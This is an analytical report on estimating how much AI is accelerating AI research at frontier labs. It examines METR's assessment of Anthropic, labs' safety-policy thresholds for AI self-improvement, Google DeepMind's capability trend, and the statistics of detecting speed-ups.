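Other published assumptions vary even more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on compute for experiments, partly to keep the model simple. The labour exponent is then zero, so faster researchers make no difference. Greenblatt says that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubling AI progress would take an uplift of about 8. Anthropic has estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed with Mythos Preview, which would be an uplift of 40 if that gain is the fourfold one from the staff poll. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of 40 would much more than double the speed of progress.

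The result depends as much on the form of the formula as on the exponent. Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. If labour and compute were instead complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and weights of 0.55 and 0.45, an uplift of 2.83 would speed up research on algorithms by a factor of 1.55. Doubling the speed of that research would take an uplift of 11, and no uplift could raise it by more than a factor of 2.22. Greenblatt thinks the truth is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

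These calculations show how Kwa's estimate can be consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace of the company's progress. Doubling that pace is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic has since decided that it meets the threshold, but according to a filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on current models.

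Growth in compute also speeds up research, even without help from AI. Kwa puts that growth at threefold a year, which under Greenblatt's exponents makes research 3^0.45 = 1.6 times as fast each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, with a factor of 2 from AI and a factor of 2.5 from compute.

### How much of the increase AI caused

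The estimates so far assume that AI caused the whole eightfold rise. But M is a before-and-after ratio, so it has the weaknesses of any interrupted time series without a comparison group. The flat trend from 2021 to 2024 strengthens the estimate, because projecting that trend forward gives the same answer as comparing with the old average. However, it doesn't rule out that other changes since 2025, such as new products or more compute per engineer, caused part of the rise.

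The count of contributors could distort M in either direction. It includes everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, according to Kwa, so sales staff who try Claude Code would lower the average, while occasional contributors who stop would raise it. He thinks a large distortion is unlikely.

The share of code that Claude writes doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't measure how much code engineers would have written without AI. Anthropic attributed more than 80% of merged code to Claude in May 2026. If new products would have led engineers to write twice as much code by hand, AI raised output by a factor of 4, even if Claude wrote every line.

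In general, if code per person would have changed by a factor of c without AI, researcher uplift is (8/c)^0.5. The last column of the table uses Greenblatt's exponent.

| Change in code per person without AI (c) | Increase due to AI | Researcher uplift | Speed of research on algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 3.16 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 1.5 | 5.3 | 2.31 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.46 |
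| 4 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 |

The first row is possible because output per person can fall as a company grows and coordination takes up more time. Errors in M shrink as they pass through the two exponents. Overstating AI's effect on code by a factor of 2 overstates researcher uplift by a factor of 1.41 and the speed of research by a factor of 1.21. Several moderate errors can still add up. With a verbosity factor of 1.83 and a c of 1.5, AI's effect on useful code is 2.9 and researcher uplift is 1.7. Research on algorithms then goes 1.34 times as fast, and AI progress as a whole goes 1.23 times as fast.

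The methods in earlier sections could improve only the estimate of M. If Anthropic had given its teams agents in random order, it could have estimated how much code the agents added, but b and the labour exponent would still be guesses. Estimating the labour exponent would also require varying the amount of compute. For instance, a lab could randomly assign extra compute to some of the teams waiting for a new model, and compare how much the model and the compute each raise the number of useful experiments a team completes.

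## Measuring acceleration across a whole AI lab

A lab can measure how fast its models improve, which avoids having to guess how faster coding translates into research progress. If a capability index rose by 15 points a year before coding agents and rises by 30 now, the rate of progress has doubled, regardless of how much of a researcher's job used to be coding. But a lab produces only a few models a year. Hiring, new computing clusters and new training methods also affect the index, so it is hard to tell how much of any change AI caused.

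### What labs have promised to watch for

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a two-part early warning threshold that has been in Anthropic's safety policy since July 2026. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

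The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" is to cause a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a level for models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

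All these thresholds depend on the cause of the change as well as its size. If a lab's models improved twice as fast only because it had bought a much larger cluster, none of the speedup would be due to AI. AI can also have a large effect that doesn't show up in a comparison with the past. Suppose the easy ideas are running out, and an index that used to rise by 15 points a year would now rise by only 10 without AI. If it still rises by 15, the trend looks unchanged even though AI has multiplied the pace by 1.5.

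### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to estimate such an effect. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not do their own tests of Anthropic's unreleased models.

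Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results someone can check. The team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's analysis amounts to an interrupted time series with a single unit, in which the slope changes in October 2025. METR's speed-up of 1.9 is the new slope divided by the old one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's graph and shows the index recently rising by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

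| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

### Why the estimate moves so much

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. It leaves out uncertainty about which models to include and how to build the index. METR got the range of 1.1 to 2.9 by varying its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

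This assumption matters because an index has no natural unit. Suppose three models released a year apart score 100, 115 and 145, so the yearly gain doubles from 15 points to 30. Another index might rank the models in the same order but place the hardest tasks closer together, giving scores of 100, 115 and 132. The second year's gain is then only 1.13 times the first. If both indexes predict the benchmark results equally well, we can't tell from the results which speed-up is right. The problem gets worse as models approach full marks on the benchmarks, because few hard tasks are left to separate the newest ones.

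METR offers two explanations for why the estimate is lower when it includes all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would suggest that 1.9 is an overestimate. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case including their models could distort the comparison.

The shape of the change is also uncertain. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's index jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise kept its old slope. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that this is no longer tenable because METR has added unreleased models, which raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay found that, without the smaller Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

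The difference matters for forecasts. A one-off jump of 4 points followed by a rise of 25 points a year gives the same total after one year as a steady rise of 29 points a year, but after five years the 29-point rise is 16 points ahead.

The graph also has fewer independent data points than dots. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them. dprkay suspects that each pair comes from the same underlying model at different stages of training. If so, each pair provides little more evidence about the trend than one model would.

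Finally, the result depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, not the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 18 points a year, the current rate of 29 is 1.6 times as fast, not 1.9.

### Where the 80% comes from

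METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It has published part of its reasoning. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but believes AI had become the main reason by October 2026.

One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking it was so large. The 80% is therefore an expert judgement, made without a comparison group, that outsiders can't check.

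To turn the guess into a factor, one can apply AI's share to the part of the speed-up above 1:

pace due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (overall speed-up − 1)

| Overall speed-up | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also put the pace due to AI at about 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4% chance of a pace that high in November 2026. They now forecast that AI will be able to replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, earlier than they previously did. A reader who found the earlier forecasts convincing should want stronger evidence than one index with a wide range. Much of the case for METR's conclusion is in the part Anthropic redacted.

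The estimates in the table also imply different levels of researcher uplift. With Greenblatt's figures from the previous section, a pace of 1.72 requires an uplift of 3.8, and a pace of 1.45 requires 2.6, which is close to Kwa's central estimate for the spring. Cotra thinks the current uplift may have to be about 10. She gives more weight to compute than Greenblatt does, and she argues that faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace.

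In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her figure, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Based on Greenblatt's figures, an uplift of 12 would make overall progress 2.9 times as fast, well above METR's central estimate.

### Two rival explanations

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argues that a change in training methods could explain Anthropic's faster progress. Progress at the industry's frontier roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. That speed-up came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up until late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same benefit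 later.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends this some support. It fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted held-out data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models.

OpenAI's case works as a placebo test because coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have doubled the pace of research. A lab's index can therefore double in slope for other reasons. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, which weakens the argument that Anthropic's original boost would have worn off, so its continued speed must come from AI. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its own speed-up. If training reasoning models caused that speed-up, the gains must have come only once Anthropic had scaled up the training. Records of how much compute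 Anthropic spent on reinforcement learning would help to test this. METR saw such records, but they aren't public.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes a different cause, growth in the compute researchers use to test their ideas. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute. If AI makes researchers faster, the lab has a strong incentive to buy more experimental compute to match. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

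Suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast and the lab also quadruples its experimental compute. In Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55 × 4^0.45 = 4. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. If the same split applied to METR's 80%, AI's direct share would be 44%.

Whether the extra compute counts as an effect of AI depends on the estimand. AI's total effect includes it if Anthropic bought it only because AI had made its researchers faster, but the second part of Anthropic's threshold excludes acceleration that comes from compute. Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic scaled up its experimental compute in this way, and only Anthropic's purchasing records could show whether it did.

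### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted evidence includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say that redactions had affected its case, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

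An outsider would need these records to check the 80% figure. For example, if algorithms had improved at a constant rate while reinforcement learning compute had tripled, the case for AI as the main cause would be much weaker. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers METR's central finding significant, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check this either, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

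METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mainly to analyse data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. Its assessment is stronger evidence than a lab's own statement, but other researchers can't reproduce it.

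### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model.

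Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and a single answer can matter a great deal in a small survey. Even if all of 15 randomly chosen employees say that a model can't do a certain job, the share of staff who think it can might still be as high as 18%.

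METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI will greatly speed up research before it can automate all of it. A survey would miss such a speed-up if its only question were whether a model can replace a researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

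Later staff polls asked about speed directly, but the answers were still hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff estimated a productivity gain of about four times, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked what the figure meant. He thought a researcher uplift of 4 very unlikely, but staff who were thinking only of their coding could honestly have given that answer.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company still considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration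 of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. The disagreement was more about how to apply a threshold of 2 to such an uncertain estimate than about the data. The public benchmark result from November does not resolve this disagreement either. If one treats METR's interval as a probability distribution, about 40% of it lies above 2.

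Anthropic could avoid some of this ambiguity by publishing its central estimate, its range and a rule for acting on them. For instance, it could commit to treating the threshold as crossed once the chance of a doubled pace exceeds 25%. The current wording already lets it act on a doubling it expects but has not observed. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but in a stock-market filing she quotes, the company wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

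### A steady trend at Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) describes an internal capability index that had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

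The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic may be real, since they use different models, training methods and working practices. But they also use different indexes, and METR's results show how much the choice of index matters. A steady trend doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because progress might not have stayed steady without it. For example, if Google DeepMind's researchers were running out of easy ideas, AI may have kept progress from slowing.

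Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon's high score has the same weakness as METR's 80%. One model above the trend isn't enough to determine how much of its score came from compute, investment or AI assistance. Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The lab may have sped up since October, or AI may have been helping all along without changing the trend.

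### How much research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures the share of work Claude leads, not how much faster the work gets done.

Suppose a lab completes 100 equal-sized tasks a month, and AI leads 26 of them without taking up any human time. If people would otherwise have done all 100 at the same speed, the lab's uplift is 100/74 = 1.35. If people would have skipped half of the AI-led tasks as not worth their time, the uplift on the remaining work is 87/74 = 1.18. If each AI-led task instead takes as much human time to supervise as to do by hand, the uplift is 1. The true figure could be well above 1.35, because AI helps with many tasks that people lead.

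Even so, if the raters applied the same standard throughout, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is strong evidence that Anthropic's researchers use AI for more than minor tasks. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate a graph of Anthropic's automation levels to forecast when AI will be able to replace all the company's researchers. Their forecast assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first.

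Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, distinguish the extent of automation from its effects on AI progress and on human oversight. They propose 14 metrics and argue that these work best together, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others. The table matches the evidence from the two labs to these metrics.

| What it describes | Related metrics from Chan and colleagues | Evidence from the labs |
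|---|---|---|
| What AI could do | Tests of AI on research tasks; trials comparing AI with humans | Anthropic's internal research tests |
| What AI does in practice | Researchers' time use; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; staff surveys | Claude leads 26% of the work; humans contribute to 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes |
| The lab's resources | Headcount; how the lab divides its compute; capital's share of research spending | Data that METR saw, mostly unpublished |
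| The pace of progress | Research tests and surveys again, compared over time | Both labs' capability indexes |

An analyst has to infer AI's effect on the pace of progress by combining the rows, because no single row gives it. If automation and progress both speed up while compute and headcount stay on their earlier trends, AI becomes a more likely cause. If compute speeds up as well, Tadepalli's explanation becomes more likely.

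Measuring how a lab divides its compute would therefore be especially useful. METR planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Chan and colleagues also want labs to compare automation in safety research with automation in capabilities research, because speeding up capabilities research more than safety research leaves less time to develop safeguards. They suggest that labs report commercially sensitive data confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals.

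### Rival labs as a comparison group

Rival labs, the obvious candidates for a donor pool, all use AI too, so comparing Anthropic with them doesn't measure how much AI has sped up Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic's index rises at 1.9 times its old rate and its rivals' indexes rise at 1.5 times theirs. The ratio, 1.27, estimates how much more Anthropic has sped up than its rivals, perhaps because it uses AI better.

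The labs also affect one another. They hire each other's researchers, copy published methods and use products built on each other's models. A rival that copied a technique Anthropic had found with AI would speed up too, so comparing the two labs would understate Anthropic's gain.

Even with five rival labs unaffected by AI for comparison, a synthetic control could not give a p-value below 1/6, because the test would rank Anthropic among only six labs. If researchers study Anthropic because it seems to be accelerating, it will tend to rank first whatever the cause.

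The industry average is no better as a comparison, because it can accelerate when no company does. Todd describes this pattern in revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. An index of the industry's best models can similarly accelerate when the lead passes from a slower lab to a faster one, even if neither lab has sped up.

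Nostalgebraist's argument resembles a multiple-baseline design in which the treatment is large-scale reasoning training. OpenAI started this training in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. With two labs, only two orders are possible, so even a perfect match between the dates could arise by chance half the time. Randomly staggering access to a new model within one lab would provide more units, and the lab could estimate how much the model adds to each unit's output. The lab couldn't use this method to estimate the effect on the capability index, because all the units contribute to the same models.

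### How long a doubling takes to show

A speed-up also takes time to detect. Suppose a lab's index has been rising by 15 points a year, and the analyst knows this earlier trend exactly. Each new model's score differs from the trend by random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lab produces a model on the day the pace changes and another every three months. If the analyst fits a new straight line to the models since the change, the 95% margin on its slope is

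1.96 × 3 / √(sum of (t − average t)²)

where t is each model's date in years. After six months there are three models, at t = 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The sum is 0.125, which gives a margin of 16.6 points a year. A doubling adds 15 points a year and a 1.3-fold speed-up adds 4.5.

| Time since the change | Models | Margin, points a year | Can it show a doubling? | Can it show a 1.3-fold rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
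| 6 months | 3 | 17 | No | No |
| 1 year | 5 | 7 | Yes | No |
| 2 years | 9 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

At six months, the analyst would miss a real doubling more often than not. After a year the analyst would almost certainly detect it, but by then the lab would have made as much progress as it used to make in two years. A 1.3-fold speed-up would reach significance after a year about one time in five, so a lab could easily have a speed-up of that size and still report "no significant speed-up."

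The example is simpler than the real problem, because METR also had to estimate the earlier trend and no one knows exactly when AI began to matter. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and their discoveries with it have to go into a later model before the index can rise. dprkay expects this lag to be fairly long, which is a reason to doubt that Mythos caused much of the improvement right after it arrived.

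An analyst can get an answer sooner by assuming that the new line starts where the old one ended. The margins then fall to 10.5 points after six months and 4.3 after a year, so a doubling could be detectable at six months. But if one large model raises the index by 4 points and the slope stays at 15, this method will produce a false speed-up, averaging 1.64 after six months and 1.36 after a year.

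Less noisy scores would help without this risk. Halving the noise to 1.5 points halves every margin in the table, so a lab could detect a doubling after six months and a 1.3-fold rise after a year. It could reduce the noise by adding harder benchmarks and repeating its tests. But it could remove the part that comes from real differences between models, such as their size, only by comparing models of the same class, which would leave it with fewer models a year.
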